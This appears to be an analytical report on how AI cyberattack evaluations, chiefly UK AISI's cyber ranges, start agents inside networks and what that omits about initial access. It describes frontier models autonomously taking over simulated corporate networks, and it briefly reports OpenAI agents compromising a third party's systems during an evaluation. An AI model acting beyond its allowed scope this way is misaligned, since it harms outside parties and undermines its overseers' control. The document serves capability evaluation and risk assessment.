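# Starting AI attackers inside the network: what cyber evaluations show and miss about initial access

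## What an assumed-breach start is and which stages it skips

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that a configuration error had started two OpenAI models further inside a simulated company network than its researchers had intended. The models took control of the network, called Zero Energy. In a statement that appears in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI said the models had begun from "a position of assumed compromise".

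An assumed-breach start is a test design that gives the attacker a foothold, meaning a first position inside the target such as a working user account or control of one machine, or at least a connection to the internal network. Security professionals more often call this an assumed breach. The test measures what the attacker does from there. Companies have long hired human specialists to run such tests. More recently, AI developers and government institutes have built them for AI agents, which are language models with tools for running commands and reading the results. They use the tests to judge whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself or make a human attacker much more effective. Many of these tests take place on a cyber range, an isolated network of machines that imitates an organisation.

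An assumed-breach start skips the part of an attack that happens before the attacker is inside the network. The size of that part depends on where the test places the agent and what an attacker would have had to do to get there.

### An intrusion in order

Calder Pumps, an invented company with 600 employees, keeps its pump designs on a server at head office, and an attacker wants them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, which groups techniques by "tactic", meaning the attacker's purpose in using them. The capitalised names below are MITRE's.

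The attacker begins outside, with Reconnaissance. Calder's perimeter is every Calder system that an outsider can reach over the internet: a website, a mail login, a gateway for staff who work from home, a portal for dealers, and a test server that an engineer set up years ago and forgot. There is no public list of these systems, and Calder itself may not have a complete one. The attacker has to build a list, work out which systems belong to Calder and which to its hosting company, and find out who works at Calder.

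Resource Development covers what the attacker prepares away from the target, such as servers to work from, email accounts, software, and sometimes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw). In ATT&CK, this stage also includes buying a ready-made foothold from criminals known as initial access brokers.

The next stage is Initial Access, in which the attacker turns an exposed system or an employee's login into a foothold. Several attempts may fail first, for example because the dealers' portal runs a version of its software that the exploit does not fit, or because an employee reports the suspicious email. The attacker cannot inspect the portal's configuration beforehand, so success there depends heavily on exploit reliability, which is how often an exploit works against a system whose exact version and settings the attacker does not know. A failed attempt can also crash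 the service or alert Calder's staff.

Everything after the foothold is post-exploitation. The attacker runs programs on the first machine (Execution), arranges a way back in after a restart (Persistence), keeps a channel open to the outside (Command and Control) and tries not to set off alarms (long listed in ATT&CK as Defense Evasion). The attacker also does reconnaissance from inside the network (Discovery), obtains passwords and other credentials (Credential Access), gains greater rights (Privilege Escalation) and moves from one machine to the next (Lateral Movement). At the design server, the attacker gathers the files (Collection) and sends them out (Exfiltration). An extortionist might also encrypt or destroy them (Impact).

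An assumed-breach start skips Reconnaissance and Initial Access entirely, and most of Resource Development, though an agent may still have to write its own tools once inside. It also reduces the work in later tactics. If the test supplies a stable command line on an internal machine, part of Execution and of Command and Control is already done. Persistence hardly matters on a range where nobody restarts the machine or removes the intruder.

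An assumed-breach start also skips target selection, which has no tactic of its own in ATT&CK. Before any of the stages above, the attacker picked Calder out of thousands of firms, and could have dropped it for an easier one at any point. On most ranges, the agent attacks one fixed network and cannot move to another. Free choice makes it easier to succeed somewhere, since the attacker needs only one weak firm among many, but it also requires judgement about where to spend effort, which a test with a fixed target cannot measure.

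In practice, the stages also don't always happen in order, and attackers can use a method of Initial Access again once they are inside. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides red teams, groups of specialists who imitate a real adversary, to organisations that request them. In an assessment that CISA (2023) described, the team used spearphishing (deceptive emails tailored to the recipient) to get onto two workstations at separate sites of a large organisation. It then drew on data from the organisation's directory of users and computers, and used spearphishing again to gain lasting access to a third machine. From there it moved to a misconfigured server and then to the domain controller, the machine that controls who may log in to what.

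A range without simulated employees leaves out phishing both as a way into the network and as a technique used from inside it. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) confirmed that the institute did not at that time evaluate whether an agent could exploit users once it was in the network.

### Six starting positions

Descriptions of AI tests often fail to distinguish between several starting points. Readers can't tell from the phrase "end-to-end" where a test begins. AISI, for example, uses it for ranges whose attack chains "begin at the point of initial network access". The table distinguishes six starting points, ordered from the least help to the most.

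| Starting position | What the test supplies | What the attacker must still do to gain a foothold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside, with only a company name | The name of the organisation | Map the perimeter, choose a system or person to attack, find a weakness, make the attack work |
| 2. Outside, with an address | One or more hostnames or network addresses | Survey what runs there, find a weakness, make the attack work |
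| 3. Outside, with a host known to be vulnerable | An address, and the assurance that the host has a weakness | Identify the weakness if the test does not name it, and exploit it |
| 4. Inside, with network reach but no login | A connection to the internal network | Find a weak internal system or obtain a login |
| 5. Inside, with a user account | A working login with ordinary rights | Nothing, though the attacker may still need a machine to work from |
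| 6. Inside, with a shell on a joined machine | Command-line control of a computer that belongs to the company's domain | Nothing |

A domain (last row) is a group of computers and accounts that one central directory manages. A machine that has joined the domain can usually query that directory, so position 6 gives an intruder more than a password alone does.

Positions 4, 5 and 6 are assumed-breach starts. Zero Energy ended up at position 4. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had network access but no domain credentials, and the error let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the external hosts. Positions 1 to 3 are all outside the network, but only an attacker at position 1 faces the whole task that Calder's attacker faced after choosing Calder. In this report, "unaided initial access" means gaining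 a foothold from outside without being given an entry point, a credential or a statement that a particular host is vulnerable. Position 3 does not meet that definition, and position 2 meets it only if the attacker is given an address and no other information, though a test's wording can easily reveal more.

One AISI evaluation sits somewhere between positions 2 and 3. The institute released some of its instructions, and Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reproduces part of them. They tell the agent to conduct a penetration test against three connected environments, identified by hostname, and to compromise all three. That task alone would put the test at position 2. But the instructions also tell the agent to imagine itself an expert in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable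 system to retrieve a hidden string. Anybody who knows such contests knows that the organisers have left a way in. The agent therefore has some reason to keep trying when an approach fails, which an attacker looking at Calder's mail login does not have.

A test's hint level is how much it tells the agent about what the weaknesses are and where to find them. It varies separately from the starting position, because a test can put an agent inside a network and tell it nothing about the weaknesses there, or leave it outside and describe the flaw in detail. The starting position depends on the accounts and connections the agent actually has, which a fictional role may not make clear. Anthropic described an evaluation in which its model Claude played an employee of a made-up company who attacks that company's internal systems. The role suggests position 5 or 6, but a test can call the agent an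 employee and still give it no login.

The six positions also do not form a scale of difficulty with equal steps. Giving the agent an address instead of a company name removes the search for the company's exposed systems and most of the choice among them. Giving it an internal connection instead of a vulnerable host removes the perimeter altogether, but an agent at position 4 may find only well-secured machines, and could do worse than an agent at position 3 facing a single badly configured web server. Results from different positions are therefore hard to compare unless the networks behind them are similar.

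### Why human testers start inside

Human security testers adopted the assumed breach for reasons that have little to do with measuring the attacker, the most obvious being limited time. A client hires a red team for a fixed number of weeks, while a real intruder can wait months for an employee to make a mistake or for a new flaw to turn up in the gateway software. A team that uses most of its time at the perimeter has little left to find out how far an intruder could get, and the client may learn only that the team failed to get in during those weeks.

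Many clients also want to assess their own defenders. CISA writes in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* that its red-team assessments are meant to judge an organisation's "detection and response capabilities". When a test starts inside the network, defenders have something to detect from the first day.

Another reason for starting inside the network is the view that some attacker will always get in. When an audience member asked about attacks that trick users into giving up their credentials, Ghanem answered that AISI's ranges assumed initial access because there are many ways to get it. The institute wanted to know whether an agent could then find its way around the network and extend its access. Earlier in the talk he had said that AISI's cyber team now ran fewer spearphishing studies on human subjects, because it thought the evidence for that threat was already good enough and its effort was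 better spent elsewhere. On this account, AISI skipped the first stage because it considered that stage achievable, and it had not measured whether its own agents could complete it.

SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) describes a similar commercial practice. The company, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, starts its engagements from assumed breach. It says adversaries "chain together misconfigurations, privileges, and identity exposures" faster than defences adapt. Many such weaknesses lie behind the perimeter. SpecterOps also complains that vendors use "red team" for penetration tests, full simulations of an adversary and compliance checks alike, so a reader can learn little from the label alone about where a test began.

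Some human tests run for longer and with fewer concessions. In early 2023 CISA assessed a US federal agency under its SILENTSHIELD programme. These assessments begin with a long simulation of a state attacker, without notice to the defenders, and measure how long an intruder could remain on the network. Such a test takes a lot of skilled labour, so starting inside the network looks like a reasonable shortcut by comparison.

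These reasons apply only partly to AI agents. A company that assumes a breach is testing its own defenses, so it hardly matters whether this particular red team could have broken in, as long as somebody could. An AI evaluation usually measures the attacker's abilities. If the tester supplies the foothold, the result doesn't show whether the agent could have gained it, however well the agent does afterwards. AISI's wording reflects this limit. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of its ranges, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained".

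Whether the missing ability matters depends on who is using the model. An inside start is right for a criminal who already has a stolen login and wants an agent to do the rest, because that criminal skips the same stages as the test. It is wrong for an agent that works alone and starts with only a company's name. The argument that somebody always gets in doesn't justify an inside start in that case, because it is about attackers as a group and the evaluation is about one agent.

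### Two organisations and one red team

A CISA advisory published on 25 August 2026 shows how much the starting position can change a result, even with human attackers. The agency's red team assessed two organisations at the same time. Organisation A was in the government services sector and Organisation B was a water and wastewater utility, and the team used nearly identical methods against both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

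IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that a neglected web application at Organisation A still accepted default passwords. The application let CISA's red team send email from an internal address, and messages from that trusted sender got the team onto four workstations. The organisation's security operations centre (SOC), the staff who watch for intrusions, did not stop it. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* adds that in one case the team triggered an alert, but the staff closed it as a false positive because nobody could establish who owned the server. The team eventually read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

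The water utility's staff detected each phishing payload as it ran, IT Pro reports, and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the red team then had to switch to an assumed-breach approach, and that the SOC also caught some of its activity from there. The team still "achieved full domain compromise" in both environments, according to CISA, as quoted in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026).

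If only the final outcome counted, the two organisations would score the same, since both lost control of their networks. But in the first stage, one let the intruders in and never reacted, while the other shut them out within minutes on every attempt and lost its domain only after the exercise gave the attacking team a new start inside the network. Two organisations are a very small sample, and the comparison does not show how an AI agent would have fared at either. It does show that an organisation can defend its perimeter well and still lose its network to an attacker who starts inside, so a success from inside does not reveal how well the perimeter is guarded.

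The utility's case also shows that the first stage is less of a yes-or-no matter than the definitions suggest. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, says the team gained initial access at both organisations, which is correct if a payload running on a workstation is enough. But at the utility, that access lasted 20 minutes at most. An assumed-breach test usually supplies a foothold that nobody is about to remove, so it skips the work of keeping access as well as gaining it. Because CISA moved its team inside, it is unknown how long a patient attacker would have needed to find another way into the utility.

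## What success from inside implies about a whole attack

CISA's red team took over the water utility's network only after the exercise gave it a position inside. What that result implies about an attack from the internet depends on how often an attacker would have gained such a position. For one attacker and one target, the relation is:

P(goal) = P(foothold) × P(goal given that foothold)

The goal is whatever the attacker wants, such as the pump designs at Calder. P(foothold) is the access rate, the chance of gaining a first position inside. The other term is the takeover rate, the chance of reaching the goal from that position. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any attack that needs a foothold, whether or not the two stages influence each other.

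The takeover rate depends on which machine or account the attacker holds, in which network, and on what happened while the attacker was getting in. An assumed-breach test estimates the rate for a foothold the testers picked, in a network they built, with the time and computing power they allowed. It gives no information about the access rate.

Risk modellers split the chain more finely. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks from ATT&CK tactics. They calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each tactic, each conditional on success so far. In some of the models, Reconnaissance and Resource Development have a probability of 1, because an attack that fails there never starts. Such failures instead reduce the number of attempts,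 and good reconnaissance raises the chances of success at later tactics. This approach is sensible, but it means that even a model of the whole attack has no separate number for the work of finding exposed systems and choosing among them.

### One target or a hundred

Suppose an agent gains a foothold at 5% of the companies it attacks and reaches its goal at 60% of the companies it enters. Its chance of success at any one company is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%. If it attacks 100 companies and the outcomes are independent, the chance that every attack fails is 0.97^100, or a little under 5%, so the agent has about a 95% chance of at least one success. With 23 companies, that chance is about 50%.

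The same agent is thus a small threat to Calder but a serious one to companies like Calder taken together. A targeted attacker, such as a rival who wants Calder's designs, has a 3% chance of success. An opportunistic attacker, such as an extortionist who will take money from anybody, can expect about three victims per hundred attempts. An assumed-breach test gives 60% in both cases, which is 20 times too high as a forecast for Calder. The extortionist's number of victims also depends on the access rate and the number of attempts, and the test measures neither.

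The 95% figure holds only if the outcomes are independent. At the opposite extreme, all 100 companies run the same gateway software and the agent has one exploit, with a 3% chance of working everywhere and a 97% chance of working nowhere. The expected number of victims is still three, but the chance of at least one is only 3%. Real campaigns fall between these extremes. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of targets, from an attack on one of them. The whole campaign uses the same phishing text or malware, so any flaw in it recurs at every target. Copies of one AI model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Defenders link the outcomes too, because the first company to notice an attack can warn others and the software's maker can issue a patch.

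### Why rates from different studies do not multiply

Multiplying an access rate from one study by a takeover rate from another can give a badly wrong estimate of how often a whole attack succeeds, even when both rates are accurate averages. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Networks | Share of all networks | Access rate | Takeover rate | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
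| Weak | 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Strong | 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Average | | 0.049 | 0.18 | 0.037 |

In one study, the agent attacks a random sample of these networks from outside, and its access rate is 4.9%. In another, the agent starts inside a random sample, and its takeover rate is 18%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.9%, but the true rate for the whole attack is 3.7%, about four times as high.

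The product is too low because the agent does not enter networks at random. Of the footholds it gains, 82% are in weak networks, where takeover is easy. The takeover rate across the networks it enters is 75%, and 0.049 × 0.75 gives the right answer. In the study that started inside a random sample of networks, nine tenths of the effort went to networks this agent would rarely have reached.

The 3.7% is an average across the networks in the example. A whole attack has a 36% chance of succeeding against a weak network and a 0.1% chance against a strong one. An attacker who could recognise the weak networks from outside and attack only those would therefore succeed about ten times as often as one who chose targets at random. Whole-attack success can also be higher than an inside score. The agent would score 10% from inside a range modelled on the strong networks, but it succeeds 36% of the time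 from outside against the weak ones.

Weak perimeters and weak interiors probably go together in real networks, since the same staff and budget usually look after both, but how closely has to be measured. The water utility is a counterexample, because it lost its domain only to a team placed inside. If networks with strong perimeters tended to have weak interiors, the product of the averages would overestimate the chance of a whole attack succeeding instead of underestimating it.

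Existing risk models deal with only part of this. Murray and colleagues make the odds at each stage depend on the AI model's benchmark scores, and they argue that this helps account for links between stages. It can account for links that come from the agent's skill, since a capable agent does well at every stage, but not for links that come from the target.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a range score as the chance that a whole attack succeeds. They translate AI companies' danger thresholds into expected yearly harm, which is the number of attacks times the chance of success times the damage per success. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they set the chance of success at 0.60 because Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. They note that the range uses a fixed route of initial access.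 Their own stage-by-stage estimate for the same attack is much lower, at 0.084, though they acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages.

Anterola and colleagues treat these as two estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of the gap arises because the stage-by-stage estimate includes a 0.60 chance of getting in, which the range does not test. Without that stage the estimate rises to 0.14, still less than a quarter of the 0.60 success rate on the range, so most of the gap must come from what happens after entry. The range result is also uncertain, because six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

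The estimated harm depends heavily on the choice of figure. The model assumes 5,000 additional ransomware attacks a year at $4 million per success, so a success rate of 0.60 gives $12 billion in yearly harm. Multiplying by the model's own access rate reduces that to $7.2 billion, and the stage-by-stage estimate gives $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues present all their values as illustrations. The lowest safety threshold they propose, any complete run of the range at a fixed computing budget, doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

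### Granted and earned footholds

Multiplying the two rates can also overestimate the attack's success, because testers may give the agent a better foothold than it would have gained itself. Suppose the 60% takeover rate comes from a test that starts on a workstation joined to the company's domain. On its own, the agent might have broken into a web server with few connections to the rest of the network and reached the goal from there only 20% of the time. With an access rate of 5%, the whole attack would then succeed in 1% of cases instead of 3%. If staff notice half of these break-ins and disconnect the server in time, the figure drops to 0.5%.

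A model that records each stage as a success or a failure cannot easily represent the alarm. Murray and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that an attacker can get in but leave identifiable traces, which lowers the odds of evading detection later. A granted foothold comes with no such traces because nobody broke in.

Different routes into a network also lead to different machines. Anterola and colleagues combine the chances of getting in by phishing (p) and by exploiting a software flaw (q) into one access rate, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If phishing works 30% of the time and an exploit 20%, and the two are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. But phishing typically leads to an employee's workstation and an exploit to a server, and each has its own takeover rate, so a test that starts from just one of them misses the other route.

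An agent that breaks in on its own occasionally has a better foothold than one placed inside. By mapping the perimeter and reading the company's public documents, it may have learned things about the network that the placed agent still has to discover. The error from starting an agent inside therefore varies in size and direction from case to case, and testers can't correct for it with a fixed discount.

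### Which attackers really start inside

The access rate hardly matters for some attackers, such as criminals who buy a login from an initial access broker instead of breaking in themselves. Such a buyer starts at position 5 in the earlier table, a working user account, or at position 6 if they bought control of a machine in the domain. The choice of test network matters as much as the position. Brokers can sell only footholds that somebody has gained, and in the example above, four fifths of those were in weak networks, so a range with good security would understate what the buyer can do. Among the scenarios that Murray and colleagues model, one starts with purchased credentials and another follows the broker, whose attack ends where an assumed-breach test begins.

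An insider, such as a disgruntled employee who uses an agent to steal files, also fits position 5 or 6. The access rate is 1, and the login itself raises no alarm. But an insider may know which server holds the designs and who looks after it, so a test that tells the agent nothing about the company is harder than the real task.

Tests that start inside the network suit a state team with its own exploits less well. An inside start is reasonable, because the team can break in itself and use the agent for the work that follows. But it wants one particular organisation, probably a well-defended one, and may need to stay there unnoticed for months. The test should therefore use a well-secured network with active defenders, and start where the team's exploit would leave it. That might be an internet gateway with no domain login, which is closer to position 4 than to an employee's laptop. The Frontier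 Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, observes that its members' safety frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm.

For a novice, most of the uncertainty lies in the access rate. Somebody with little skill needs the agent to do everything, including choosing the victim, so only positions 1 and 2 represent the task. An agent that scores 60% from inside might have an access rate near zero, in which case the novice achieves nothing, or one of 5%, in which case a persistent novice will eventually succeed somewhere. This uncertainty matters for policy because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, help to non-experts is one of the two kinds of cyber threshold that the frameworks typically contain. The other is an attack that an AI system carries out by itself. A novice with money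 can buy access instead, and then becomes the first kind of attacker described here.

An AI agent deployed inside a company gets its access from the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to severe harm from a capable model: misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The second risk exists during internal development as well as after release. For an agent deployed inside a company, the important unknowns are whether it would attempt an attack and whether monitoring would stop it. A capability test should copy the agent's real accounts, tools and permissions, which may give it wider access than any of the six positions. This applies only to that company's network, because the agent is an outsider to every other company. In the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI mentions, OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems during a cyber evaluation,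 so a test starting inside the network would have represented only part of what they did.

### Google DeepMind's search for the costly stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that advanced AI is most dangerous in this field when it drastically reduces the time, money or skill needed for a stage of an attack. A high score on a stage that already needed few resources makes little difference to attackers. Evaluators should therefore find out which stages hold attackers back and test those.

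The framework has four steps:

1. Evaluators assemble a set of typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 instances in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, together with incident records from Google and its security firm Mandiant. They settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws.
2. They look for bottlenecks, the stages that present attackers with the greatest hurdles. The evidence came from detailed timelines of past intrusions and from experts who estimated the relative cost of each stage in historical cases.
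3. They design tests for those bottlenecks under realistic conditions, and measure how much time or expertise the AI saves, how reliably it succeeds and whether it can repeat the work against many targets.
4. They combine the results into a score for how far the model could reduce the cost of attacks.

Measuring repetition helps show how attacking one target differs from attacking a hundred. Comparing the work each stage takes also shows when a test that starts inside the network is good enough. If breaking in takes 40 hours of expert work and everything afterwards takes 10, an agent that halves the work inside saves 5 hours out of 50, while one that halves the work of breaking in saves 20. For an attacker who can buy a login cheaply, most of the work may come after entry, and a test that starts inside then covers the right stage. The stage that takes the most work depends on the attacker,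 so one list of such stages will not fit every threat model.

The first benchmark built on the framework was much simpler than the framework's design. It had 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since overtaken, solved 11 of them. Each challenge came with a goal and details of the environment, and the exploitation challenges limited the agent to a narrow scope, such as a single service or machine. Rodriguez and colleagues reported solve rates for groups of skills and inferred possible cost savings from them. They concluded that existing evaluations gave much attention to exploitation but neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. However, a prepared challenge is a limited measure of reconnaissance, because someone has already decided what the agent should look at.

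The Frontier Model Forum has since recommended bottleneck assessments as evidence for threshold decisions. Its list covers help with planning, discovery of unknown flaws, complex malware, privilege escalation and autonomous attacks on systems set up to resist attack. It has no separate entry for gaining a foothold through a known flaw or a stolen login, though an attacker can get in that way without a new flaw or complex malware.

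### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, includes a Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model can reach this level by meeting either of two conditions. Under the zero-day condition, the model must be able to find flaws unknown to the software's maker and build working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems without human help. Under the end-to-end condition, it must be able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

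Taken literally, the end-to-end condition requires a test from position 1. A goal such as obtaining Calder's pump designs names the company and leaves the rest to the agent. A more general goal, such as making money by extortion, would also let the agent choose the company, but none of the six positions does this. A test from position 2 could provide substantial evidence, but at position 3 the agent has received much more than a goal.

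Success from positions 4 to 6 can't satisfy the condition for an outside attack, however well defended the interior, because the testers have carried out part of the attack themselves. AISI's Zero Energy result has this limitation, since the models began inside a hardened network. A developer could instead define the attack as an insider's, beginning at the employee's desk, but should say so. Failure from inside is more informative, because an agent that repeatedly fails to take over a hardened network from a good foothold is unlikely to manage it from the internet, provided the testers gave it enough time and suitable tools.

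A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and take over a network from inside may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. A developer who infers that it can is again multiplying rates across studies. Finding a flaw in a laboratory copy of a browser also doesn't show that the model can reliably exploit a company's gateway.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the OpenAI model, Irregular found that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra averaged 100% on individual challenges in network attack simulation and 100% on those in vulnerability research and exploitation, so multiplying these scores would have predicted certain success. Its 52% score on evasion may partly explain the difference.

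OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, and the evidence it described concerns the zero-day condition. The model built exploits for known flaws, found new ones in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and chained them together. OpenAI did not describe the model attacking an organisation from a high-level goal. Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so the classification does not establish that Astra can carry out a whole attack. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports the same kind of evidence for a later model, which OpenAI's researchers used to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

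The conditions may change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The wording that OpenAI applied to Astra two weeks later still did not specify where an end-to-end attack begins.

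## Cyber ranges that start the AI agent inside the network

Much of the public evidence on whether an AI agent can take over a whole company network comes from a few cyber ranges, and AISI built the most widely reported of them. In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with a connection to the network it attacks. The ranges differ in how much this connection helps the agent and how much it has to find out for itself.

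### The Last Ones

The Last Ones imitates a small corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent has the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

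The network is an easy target in several ways. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The designers also deliberately built in the attack path.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places the start of all its attack chains at the point of initial network access, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* refers to networks "where initial access has already been gained". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also from AISI, describes the range as running from "initial reconnaissance through to full network takeover". This reconnaissance must therefore be internal, which ATT&CK calls Discovery, rather than a search of the internet for the company's exposed systems. AISI's posts mention network access but no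 login, so the start fits position 4 best.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. The table gives results for five models or model versions, with intervals showing which true completion rates are compatible with the results of so few runs.

| Model | Complete runs | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
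| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

These intervals are too wide for fine distinctions. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the range twice as often as the first, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

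The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release its Kimi K3 model as open-weight, so that anyone could download and run it. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and again supplied the initial network access. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. AISI had attached almost the same condition to its finding about Mythos Preview.

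The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploit development tasks, each involving a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the most capable models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. A model can thus complete The Last Ones, as Kimi K3 did once, without being able to turn a flaw in a hardened program into a full exploit. An attacker might need that skill if the only way in is a well-maintained gateway.

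AISI's second range from this period, Cooling Tower, also begins after initial access, but it concerns operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections and failed to complete the range, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

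### Zero Energy

AISI built harder networks because of the limits of The Last Ones. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that it has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's directory of users and computers, and a forest is its outermost boundary, so administrators of one forest do not automatically have rights in another. The company's administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

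The agents worked from a Kali Linux machine, without a login. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and they had to prove it by recovering the password hash (the scrambled form in which the system stores a password) of that domain's built-in Administrator account. AISI told them only the objective.

AISI also planted no route to the goal, so the range, unlike The Last Ones, was not guaranteed to have a solution. The builders spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

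Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Solved, of completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

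Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, and eleven in eleven give 72% to 100%. These intervals cover only chance variation between runs on this network. Another hardened company would have different software and different configuration mistakes, so 23 successes on one network don't show how much the success rate would vary between companies.

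### What the router error removed

The agents' machine was closer to the goal than intended. In explaining the error, AISI refers to external hosts that an agent would otherwise have had to compromise to reach the protected services behind them. The intended start was therefore outside the inner network, close to position 2, where an attacker has addresses to examine and must find a way in.

AISI treats the fault as a mistake in the test. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and AISI had not planted the route, but the fault made the external hosts unnecessary, and they were the only part of Zero Energy that represented a perimeter. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

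Both Astra models still gained administrative control of a hardened Windows domain without human help, starting with only a network connection and no login. They had to gain a first foothold on a company machine themselves, whereas testers provide one to an agent that starts at position 5 or 6. However, the machines were internal, and companies normally make their domain controllers unreachable from the internet.

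The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds, because the fault was in the range's router, so the older model presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Infosecurity Magazine goes further and calls the Astra models far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the magazine gives no result for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. AISI had tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which had an attack path to find.

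It remains unknown how often either Astra model would have taken the external hosts. The twelve runs suggest a takeover rate from inside of between 74% and 100%. If an agent got past the external hosts 5% of the time, and its position afterwards was no worse than the one the fault provided, the whole attack would succeed in about 4% to 5% of attempts. If it got past them 90% of the time, the figure would be 67% to 90%. More runs from inside would narrow both estimates but would not show which is closer to the truth. Engadget's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try" describes the one stage that the cyber range ended up not testing.

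### What the network lacked

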